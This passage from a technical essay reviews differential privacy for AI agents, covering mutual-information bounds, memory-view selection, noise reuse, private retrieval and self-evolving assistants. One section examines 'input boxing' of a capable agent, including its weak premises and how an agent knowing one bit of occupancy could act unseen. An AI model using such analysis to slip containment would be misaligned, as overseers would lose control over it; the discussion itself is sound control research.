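about one record to an observer who already knows all the others. At ε = 0.1, that is 0.01 nats, or about one seventieth of a bit.

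For a whole database of n records, the bound is min(nε, (nε)²). With a thousand people and ε = 0.1, it is 100 nats, or 144 bits. An exact headcount between 0 and 1,000 contains at most 10 bits, so the bound does not limit what the agent can learn about the total. "Occupied or empty" contains one bit if both are equally likely, and a single reading with noise of scale 10 reveals more than 0.999 bits of that.

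If the records are correlated, as they were on the shuttle bus, the bound for one record can fail for an observer who knows less. In an extreme example from Cuff and Yu, all n records are equal, either all 0 or all 1 with equal probability, and for large n a private average reveals almost one bit about each person. The same thing happens in the tower on a holiday, when the agent can infer from a reading near zero that Anna is out too.

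*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) shows that differential privacy limits mutual information, but low mutual information doesn't guarantee differential privacy, partly because the measure depends on how likely each input is. Cuff and Yu avoid this dependence by taking the worst case over all input distributions. Even their version gives no general protection to groups. They describe a mechanism that reveals at most ε · ln 2 nats about either of two records to someone who knows the other, but can reveal an unlimited amount about the pair.

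Limiting what the output reveals about anything in the data would require a stronger definition, which Cuff and Yu discuss as free-lunch privacy. It makes every pair of databases indistinguishable at ε, so the output can never contain more than ε nats of information about anything in the data. For a headcount of up to a thousand people at ε = 0.1, this would require Laplace noise of scale 10,000.

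### Limiting what an agent can work out

Someone worried about a very capable agent might still hope to use a private stream to keep it ignorant of its surroundings. A web search and a search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no proposal for using differential privacy to restrict the information an AI system receives from its surroundings.

Existing work on agents uses the definition for other purposes. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, describes private document retrieval and private synthetic data, which protect the people whose records the agent uses. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) trains an agent in pairs of simulated worlds that differ only in one private fact. The aim is to stop unauthorised observers of the agent from telling the two worlds apart beyond a budget ε. This limits what others learn from the agent, but the agent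 itself knows the fact.

The closest proposal is "input boxing", which Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain of the research group Convergence Analysis describe in *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*. It doesn't use differential privacy. They call an agent boxed if it has less information about the outside world than even a minimal escape would require, regardless of how intelligent it is. An attempt to achieve this with a private stream would rest on four premises:

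1. The agent learns about its surroundings only through the stream.
2. A small ε prevents the stream from revealing the state of the surroundings.
3. This limit holds however long the agent runs.
4. An agent that knows little about its surroundings can do little to them.

It is hard to make the stream the only source of information. Mckernon and Shovelain point out that an agent also has what it learned in training and what it can deduce from that. For example, a language model can guess without a headcount that an office tower is empty at three on a Sunday morning. Mckernon and Shovelain add that nearby voices could subtly affect the image from even a crude camera.

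The claim about small ε is true of facts that depend on one or a few records, but not of "occupied or empty". A slightly smaller ε doesn't fix this, because hiding 200 people takes 200 times as much noise as hiding one.

How long noise can hide a fact depends on the fact and the mechanism. The binary tree mechanism can protect one entry for an entire planned run. But a lasting condition, such as a closed floor, affects many people's records at many readings, so noise that would hide it for an hour may not hide it for a month.

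Mckernon and Shovelain base the link between knowledge and power on Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd's result that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could otherwise. They also cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, which holds that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. Neither result rules out harm by an agent that knows little about a system. An agent can lock every door in the tower without a headcount, and it doesn't have to be a good regulator to do damage.

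A small amount of information can also be very useful to an agent. The researcher John Wentworth gives the counterexample of a short password that unlocks a long message. Mckernon and Shovelain reply that the password helps only if the agent can then read the message, which a boxed agent could not do. This reply assumes that the owners have restricted every other source of information, so it depends on the first premise. An agent also doesn't always need a long message. If it wants to move something through the loading bay unseen, it needs only one bit, which is whether anyone is there.

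Owners can limit what the agent learns about its surroundings more directly by sending it less information. An hourly signal that is either "busy" or "quiet" carries at most 24 bits a day, however many people are in the building. Owners can also delay the information, an idea Mckernon and Shovelain credit to Deric Cheng. An agent that receives only day-old information is much weaker at anything that requires speed. Neither measure protects Anna by itself, since her arrival could change an exact signal from "quiet" to "busy". If the system computes the signal from the noisy headcount, differential privacy limits what the signal reveals about her, and the signal's small size limits what it reveals about everything else. The agent will still usually know whether the building is busy, because the owners chose to send it that information.

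## Language-model agents with long-term memory

Suppose Anna has type 2 diabetes and uses a personal assistant, a language-model agent that remembers what she has told it. Every day, the canteen's ordering app asks the assistant what she would like for lunch. The app can't open the assistant's memory, and the assistant never mentions diabetes. But it keeps choosing meals with little sugar, and after a few weeks the app can guess that she has diabetes.

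Here the app is the observer, and it may itself be an agent that chooses each question after reading the last answer. As with the visitors' questions about the tenants' calendars, post-processing doesn't protect Anna. User-level privacy doesn't suit this case either, because everything in the assistant's memory is about Anna, and hiding her whole history would mean giving nearly the same answers whoever the user was. Lin, Wang and Zhang point out in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) that a useful guarantee for a single-user agent has to cover something smaller, such as one event, one period or one attribute.

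### Choosing a view instead of revealing a memory

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) protects attributes such as diabetes or debt. It splits the assistant into a trusted interface, which reads the memories, and a language model, which writes the answers without seeing the memories. The interface passes the model only a "view", an instruction from a fixed public list, such as "give blood-sugar-conscious advice". A view describes a kind of answer and contains no facts about Anna.

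The memory consists of numbered positions, sorted into slots such as health, food and finance. For each protected attribute, the system's designers list every position that could contain a clue to it. Suppose positions 1 to 3 contain clues to Anna's diabetes and positions 3 to 5 contain clues to a debt. Position 3, which holds a note about cheap low-sugar meals, belongs to both groups. Two memories are neighbours with respect to diabetes if they differ only in the contents of positions 1 to 3.

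When the app asks a question, the interface works through these steps:

1. It uses the question and the earlier conversation to choose the relevant slots and the positions to read.
2. It finds every protected attribute whose group contains one of those positions. Reading positions 2 and 3 for a question about dinner affects both diabetes and debt.
3. It checks the ledger for each affected attribute. If the next selection would take any ledger past its cap, B, the interface uses a fixed generic view and charges nothing.
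4. Otherwise, it scores each view by how well it fits the question and the memories, picks one with the exponential mechanism, and adds the selection's ε to every affected ledger.
5. The language model receives the question, the view and the earlier conversation, and writes the answer.

The exponential mechanism picks view v with probability

exp(ε·u(v)/(2Δ)) / Σ exp(ε·u(v′)/(2Δ)),

where u(v) is the view's score, the sum covers all the views on the list, and Δ is the most that a change within one group can alter any score. Such a change multiplies or divides the top of the fraction by at most e^(ε/2). The sum at the bottom changes by at most the same factor, so the probability as a whole changes by at most e^ε.

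When the privacy budget is small, the mechanism chooses almost at random. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, memories can change a score by at most 0.6, and each selection usually has ε = 0.667. If the list had only two views, both equally relevant, and Anna's memories added the full 0.6 to one view's score, the mechanism would pick that view only 58% of the time.

Over a conversation, the factors for the selections multiply, and the ledger keeps their product within e^B. At B = 2, the odds the app assigns to Anna having diabetes can change by a factor of at most 7.4, which can raise a 10% probability to 45%. The proof covers apps that adapt their questions to earlier answers and apps that can see which views the interface picked.

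### What the proof requires

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The designers have put every memory that could hint at an attribute into its group.
- The list of views is the same whatever the memories contain.
- Every read charges all the attributes it affects, and the interface checks the caps every time.
- The choice of slots, positions and ε doesn't depend on the contents of the memories.
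- The interface keeps the memories and scores secret, and releases a memory-based view only through the exponential mechanism.
- The answers and any visible signals, such as a notice that the budget has run out, depend only on public information and earlier outputs.

Complete grouping is difficult in practice. Suppose the assistant has also stored a remark that Anna no longer eats cake at office birthdays. If the designers leave that remark out of the diabetes group, the guarantee doesn't cover what it reveals.

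The condition on reading rules out ordinary memory search, which fetches the entries closest in meaning to the question. Kim and colleagues' interface reads from fixed positions instead. To search by content, it would need a private search method and would have to count the privacy loss against every affected attribute.

Neighbouring memories must also have the same layout. A real assistant changes the layout as it adds, merges and summarises memories, and Lin and colleagues note that a changing layout needs its own analysis.

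An app might also try to distinguish memories that differ in several attributes. The bound is then the sum of the caps for a set of groups that together cover all the differences. For memories that differ in diabetes and debt, each with a cap of 2, the bound is 4.

### Sixteen questions and three selections

To test the system, Kim and colleagues generated 320 pairs of artificial memories. The two memories in each pair differed only in the evidence for one attribute: diabetes, pregnancy, severe debt or a recent job loss. Three language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, answered the same 16 questions for both memories. Eight questions were relevant to the attribute, four were neutral but from the same area, and four were distractions.

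A trained classifier, acting as the auditor, then tried to tell from the answers which memory the assistant had used. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random conversation with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On pairs held out from training, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.54 for DP-MemView's online mode with a cap of 2, and 0.84 to 0.94 when the language model received the raw memories. Deleting explicit mentions of the attribute from the answers helped little, as the AUC was still 0.79 to 0.89.

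A second test applied the same auditors, without retraining, to 80 pairs built with text from public datasets. The AUC was 0.54 to 0.56 in online mode and 0.68 to 0.73 with raw memories.

These results show how one auditor performed, not the most leakage the guarantee allows. A mechanism with a total ε of 2 could allow an AUC of up to 0.88, above the 0.84 the auditor reached with Qwen and raw memories. The test set also seems small. The detection rates reported for the artificial memories are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 pairs and a standard error of about 0.05 for the AUC.

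Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored how well the answers were personalised. The table gives the results for Qwen on the artificial memories. "Supported" measures the personalisation an attribute calls for when the memory contains that attribute, and "unsupported" measures personalisation for the attribute when the memory lacks it.

| What the language model receives | AUC | Supported | Unsupported |
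|---|---|---|---|
| Generic view only | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Raw memories | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Memories with placeholders for protected items | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| DP-MemView, online | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| DP-MemView, budget planned in advance | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Online mode without the cap | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Best-fitting view every time, up to the cap | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

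Compared with the generic view, the online mode raised supported personalisation by 0.080 and unsupported personalisation by 0.075. The two scores use different checklists, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gain appears to have come from giving everyone low-sugar advice more often, whether or not they had diabetes. Always choosing the best-fitting view raised only the supported score, but the AUC rose to 0.75 and no finite ε applied. The basic conflict in this setting is that advice that accurately fits Anna's condition also reveals it.

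The online mode sets each selection's ε to a third of the cap, so an attribute gets three selections. The guarantee lasts because every later question that would need memories about that attribute gets the generic view instead of a personalised one. In the experiment, these memories could influence at most three of the eight relevant answers. If the canteen app asks one relevant question a day, Anna's diabetes stops influencing the assistant's choice of view after the third day.

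The other mode divides the budget among all planned selections. With eight selections, each gets ε = 0.25, and in the two-view example the mechanism would pick the better view only 53% of the time. This mode also requires knowing how many relevant questions the app will send.

When the cap was removed with Qwen, eight charges of 0.667 brought the total loss to 5.33, and the AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.60. Kim and colleagues prepared 32 questions for each pair but report results for only 16. For longer runs, in their appendix, they analyze two views whose scores swap when the attribute is present. If the app can tell which view lies behind each answer, one selection can multiply its odds by e^(1/3), so seven selections in the same direction are enough to exceed the bound for a cap of 2. With one relevant question a day and no cap, the expected log-odds after a year would be about 20, or odds of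 roughly 500 million to one.

### Adding noise once to each fact

Anna's phone stored one noisy answer about her knee and repeated it. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to assistants that send numbers, such as laboratory results, to outside services.

The RootGuard system adds noise once to each original value, called a root. It stores the noisy roots and calculates every later answer from them. If a service asks for Anna's height, weight and body mass index, RootGuard computes the index from the noisy height and weight, so the third answer reveals nothing beyond the first two. A service that repeats a question gets the same answer.

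If each answer gets separate noise, a service could average repeated answers to reduce the noise. A derived value could also reveal the value it was computed from much more precisely than its ε suggests. Suppose a service asks for the square of a value near 50. Changing the value by 1 changes its square by about 100, so noise that hides a change of 1 in the square hides a change of only 0.01 in the original value. Anshumaan and colleagues prove that the privacy loss can grow by a factor as large as the function's steepest slope, which exceeds 100 for some common medical formulas.

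A test of RootGuard used eight medical calculations with data from a US health survey. An attacker who knew the method estimated the most probable original values. With separate noise, the estimates were off by 21.8% after one query and by 6.2% after 16, close to the fourfold improvement that averaging 16 answers would give. With RootGuard, repeated queries did not improve the attacker's estimates.

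At ε = 0.1, RootGuard's medical results had an average error of 7.8%, compared with 20.3% for separate noise. Both methods had the same total budget of (2k + 1)ε for k roots. Separate noise divides this budget among 2k + 1 answers, while RootGuard can use all of it on the k roots. But RootGuard draws its noise before the conversation starts, so the assistant has to know or assume in advance how many answers separate noise would have covered. The methods ranked in the same order in 21,600 sessions in which the language model GPT-5.4 nano made the tool calls.

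The guarantee for a root is weaker than ordinary differential privacy because it depends on distance. Two possible values x and x′ can produce the same output with probabilities that differ by a factor of up to e^(ε·d(x, x′)). If d counts steps on a grid and ε = 0.1, an observer can hardly distinguish neighbouring grid values, but the factor for values 50 steps apart can reach about 148. The service may therefore learn that Anna's blood sugar is high without learning the exact reading.

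Reusing a noisy choice could also make Kim and colleagues' budget last longer. The interface could use the full ε = 2 on one selection about Anna's diabetes and keep that view for as long as her condition lasts. In the two-view example, it would pick the better view 73% of the time, and showing that view again would use no more budget. But 27% of users would keep getting the wrong view. As with the stored answer about Anna's knee, making a new selection when circumstances change would use more budget.

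### Noise in the question and in the wording

The assistant may also send its own questions to a larger language model at another company, and that company is then the observer. *AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes giving each question its own budget, based on how sensitive the question is, how confident the local model is that it can answer without help, and how many questions the user has already asked. The assistant then applies randomised response to names, dates and identifiers. If there are k possible values, it keeps the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1).

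The basic setting for high privacy is ε = 0.05. With only eight possible names, the assistant then keeps the right one 13% of the time, compared with 12.5% if it picked at random. If the answer depended on the name, the question would often be useless to the remote model. For many questions the name doesn't matter, but Gaikwad didn't test this with live language models.

The evaluation simulated 100 users with ten questions each and repeated the simulation 30 times. Each user had a total privacy budget between 1 and 2. The high-privacy version sent about two thirds of the questions to the remote model and answered the rest locally. One published setting is puzzling because it adds Laplace noise with scale 30 to a proposed budget that is never above 0.1. Taken literally, this would usually make the first question's budget negative or larger than the user's total budget.

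A language model's own random choice of words could in principle provide some privacy too. For each possible next token, a word or part of a word, the model calculates a score called a logit. It then picks a token with probability proportional to exp(logit/T), where T is the temperature. This is the formula of the exponential mechanism. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, use it for an agent that answers questions from a company database. If changing one record can alter any logit by at most Δ, each token satisfies pure differential privacy with ε at most 2Δ/T. For a message of L tokens, the bound is

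ε ≤ 2ΔL/T.

Even if one record could change the logits by only 0.1, the bound for a 100-token message at T = 1 would be 20. The owners would have to raise the temperature to 20 to reduce the bound to 1. A sensible word that was 22,000 times as likely as a nonsensical one at T = 1 would then be only 1.6 times as likely. A record in the model's prompt can change the logits by far more than 0.1, for example when a question is directly about that record.

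Yang and Zhu tested how privacy loss changes with temperature in GPT-2, an early language model. They gave it two neighbouring databases of security incidents and sampled 250 answers of each length (2, 5 and 10 tokens) at temperatures between 0.1 and 2. The measured privacy loss generally fell as the temperature rose. A sample of this size can't rule out rare answers that reveal much more, and the analysis covers only one message at a time.

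### Searching private documents

An assistant with a large archive usually searches it and adds the passages it finds to the language model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This creates two privacy risks. The company that stores the archive may learn what the assistant searches for, and anyone who reads the answers may learn what the documents contain.

Adding noise can hide a search query from the storage company. RemoteRAG, one of the systems that Lin and colleagues review, adds noise to the query's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. As with RootGuard's roots, the protection depends on distance, so it hides the exact query better than the general topic. The privacy losses from separate searches add up.

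Encryption avoids this accumulation. PRAG compares encrypted queries with encrypted documents, so the server can't read either. This assumes that the server follows the protocol and can't break the encryption. According to Lin and colleagues, the protection doesn't hide access patterns or defend against a server that actively probes the system. Opal, a storage system for assistants' memories, also hides which records the assistant reads by combining secure hardware with a method that disguises each access. But a server can still learn from what the system reveals openly, such as the type of each operation.

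None of this protects the documents from someone who reads the answers. The assistant could find Anna's medical letter through a perfectly private search and still reveal her secret by quoting the letter to the canteen app. Protecting the documents requires adding noise to the answers or to the archive itself. *Agents That Know Too Much* covers both approaches. If each retrieval uses part of a privacy budget, the budget eventually runs out, whereas an assistant can search an artificial archive created with differential privacy without limit. Adding new documents requires a new release of that archive. Profile-DP, which Lin and colleagues also review, takes the second approach by adding noise to a user's profile, so the privacy loss grows only when a new noisy version is created.

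### Agents that learn from private experience

Some assistants also change themselves by rewriting their instructions after a failure, adjusting a model of the user's preferences, or turning a successful task into a reusable skill. Lin and colleagues call these self-evolving agents and trace one fact through such a system.

Suppose Anna can't take evening appointments. The fact is in her assistant's memory and in the past conversations from which it improves its instructions. If the assistant makes K private calls to write candidate instructions, each with parameters (ε₀, δ₀), then chooses among them with ε_v and later reads her memory through DP-MemView, the combined guarantee is

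(Kε₀ + ε_v + B, Kδ₀).

With ten calls at ε₀ = 0.1, ε_v = 0.5 and B = 2, the total ε is 3.5. K has to include failed attempts and rejected candidates. The formula also assumes that everything the observer sees comes from these private outputs or from public information.

An action that uses the raw memory breaks this assumption. Suppose a clinic offers two daytime appointments and one in the evening, and the assistant must never book the evening one for Anna. With the fact in memory, the probability of an evening booking is 0. Differential privacy requires the probability without the fact to be at most e^ε · 0 + δ = δ. So the assistant can almost never book the evening appointment for anyone, including people who would prefer it. The alternatives are to risk a booking that Anna can't keep or to give up the guarantee for that action.

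Protecting more of a user's feedback also makes learning harder. Lin and colleagues trained a small preference model on 24 artificial user profiles, each with room for 64 feedback labels. After 16 updates at ε = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the model's average accuracy was 79.1% when one label was protected and 57.2% when 16 were. Guessing would give 50%. On real film ratings from 24 people, accuracy was 55.6% and 50.2%, but it was only 56.3% even without privacy noise.

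Deleting a memory doesn't remove the summaries and other entries that the assistant has already derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe AfterDeleteBench, a test with 200 pairs of artificial profiles. When the system deleted only the original record, someone could still reconstruct the deleted fact in 73.5% of cases. Deleting all the recorded derived entries as well reduced this to zero, but this requires a complete record of where each entry came from. In Lin and colleagues' own simulation, losing half of that record in continuous stretches caused the clean-up to miss 79% of derived entries.

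Deletion doesn't restore any privacy budget either, and neither does Anna's later agreement to share more data.

### From one session to a lifetime

These proposals protect different things for different lengths of time, so their values of ε aren't directly comparable.

| Work | What the guarantee hides | How long the total stays bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One attribute and all the memories in its group | One whole interaction, or a lifetime if the ledger never restarts |
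| Anshumaan and colleagues | Original numerical values, with less protection between distant ones | Any number of answers about the same values, but new values add to the loss |
| Gaikwad | One name, date or identifier in a question | Until the user's budget runs out, apart from a separate cost for revealing which questions go to the remote model |
| Yang and Zhu | One database record | One message |
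| Lin and colleagues | One fact, in every example and memory it affects | A list of releases fixed in advance |

Kim and colleagues set every ledger to zero at the start of an interaction. If Anna's assistant starts a new interaction with the canteen app each month, with a cap of 2, the bound for a year is 24. The bounds also add up across apps if each app has its own ledger and the apps share data. To bound the total for a lifetime, the assistant would need a single permanent ledger for each attribute, shared across all apps, and would have to accept generic answers once the budget ran out.

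An agent may search documents, query a database, write to memory and message another agent during one task. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey from June 2026, finds no framework that combines the privacy protections for these steps into one guarantee for the whole session, and identifies this as the most important technical gap. DP-MemView, published two months later, closes part of the gap by accounting for the privacy loss from every memory-based view in a conversation. It doesn't cover database queries, new memories or actions outside the interface.

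The same survey covers agents in smart buildings. It warns that these agents can infer where people are from streams of readings that look harmless individually, and that occupants may not have agreed to each use of their data. It also finds no benchmark that tracks an agent across databases, documents, tools, memory and messages to other agents under one privacy policy.

The experiments described here all test assistants that hold private data, or simulations of them, rather than long-running agents that receive a private stream. They are also short. Kim and colleagues' conversations lasted 16 turns, Gaikwad's simulated users asked ten questions each, and Anshumaan and colleagues' attacker made at most 16 queries. By comparison, the agent in the tower receives 16 headcounts in four hours.
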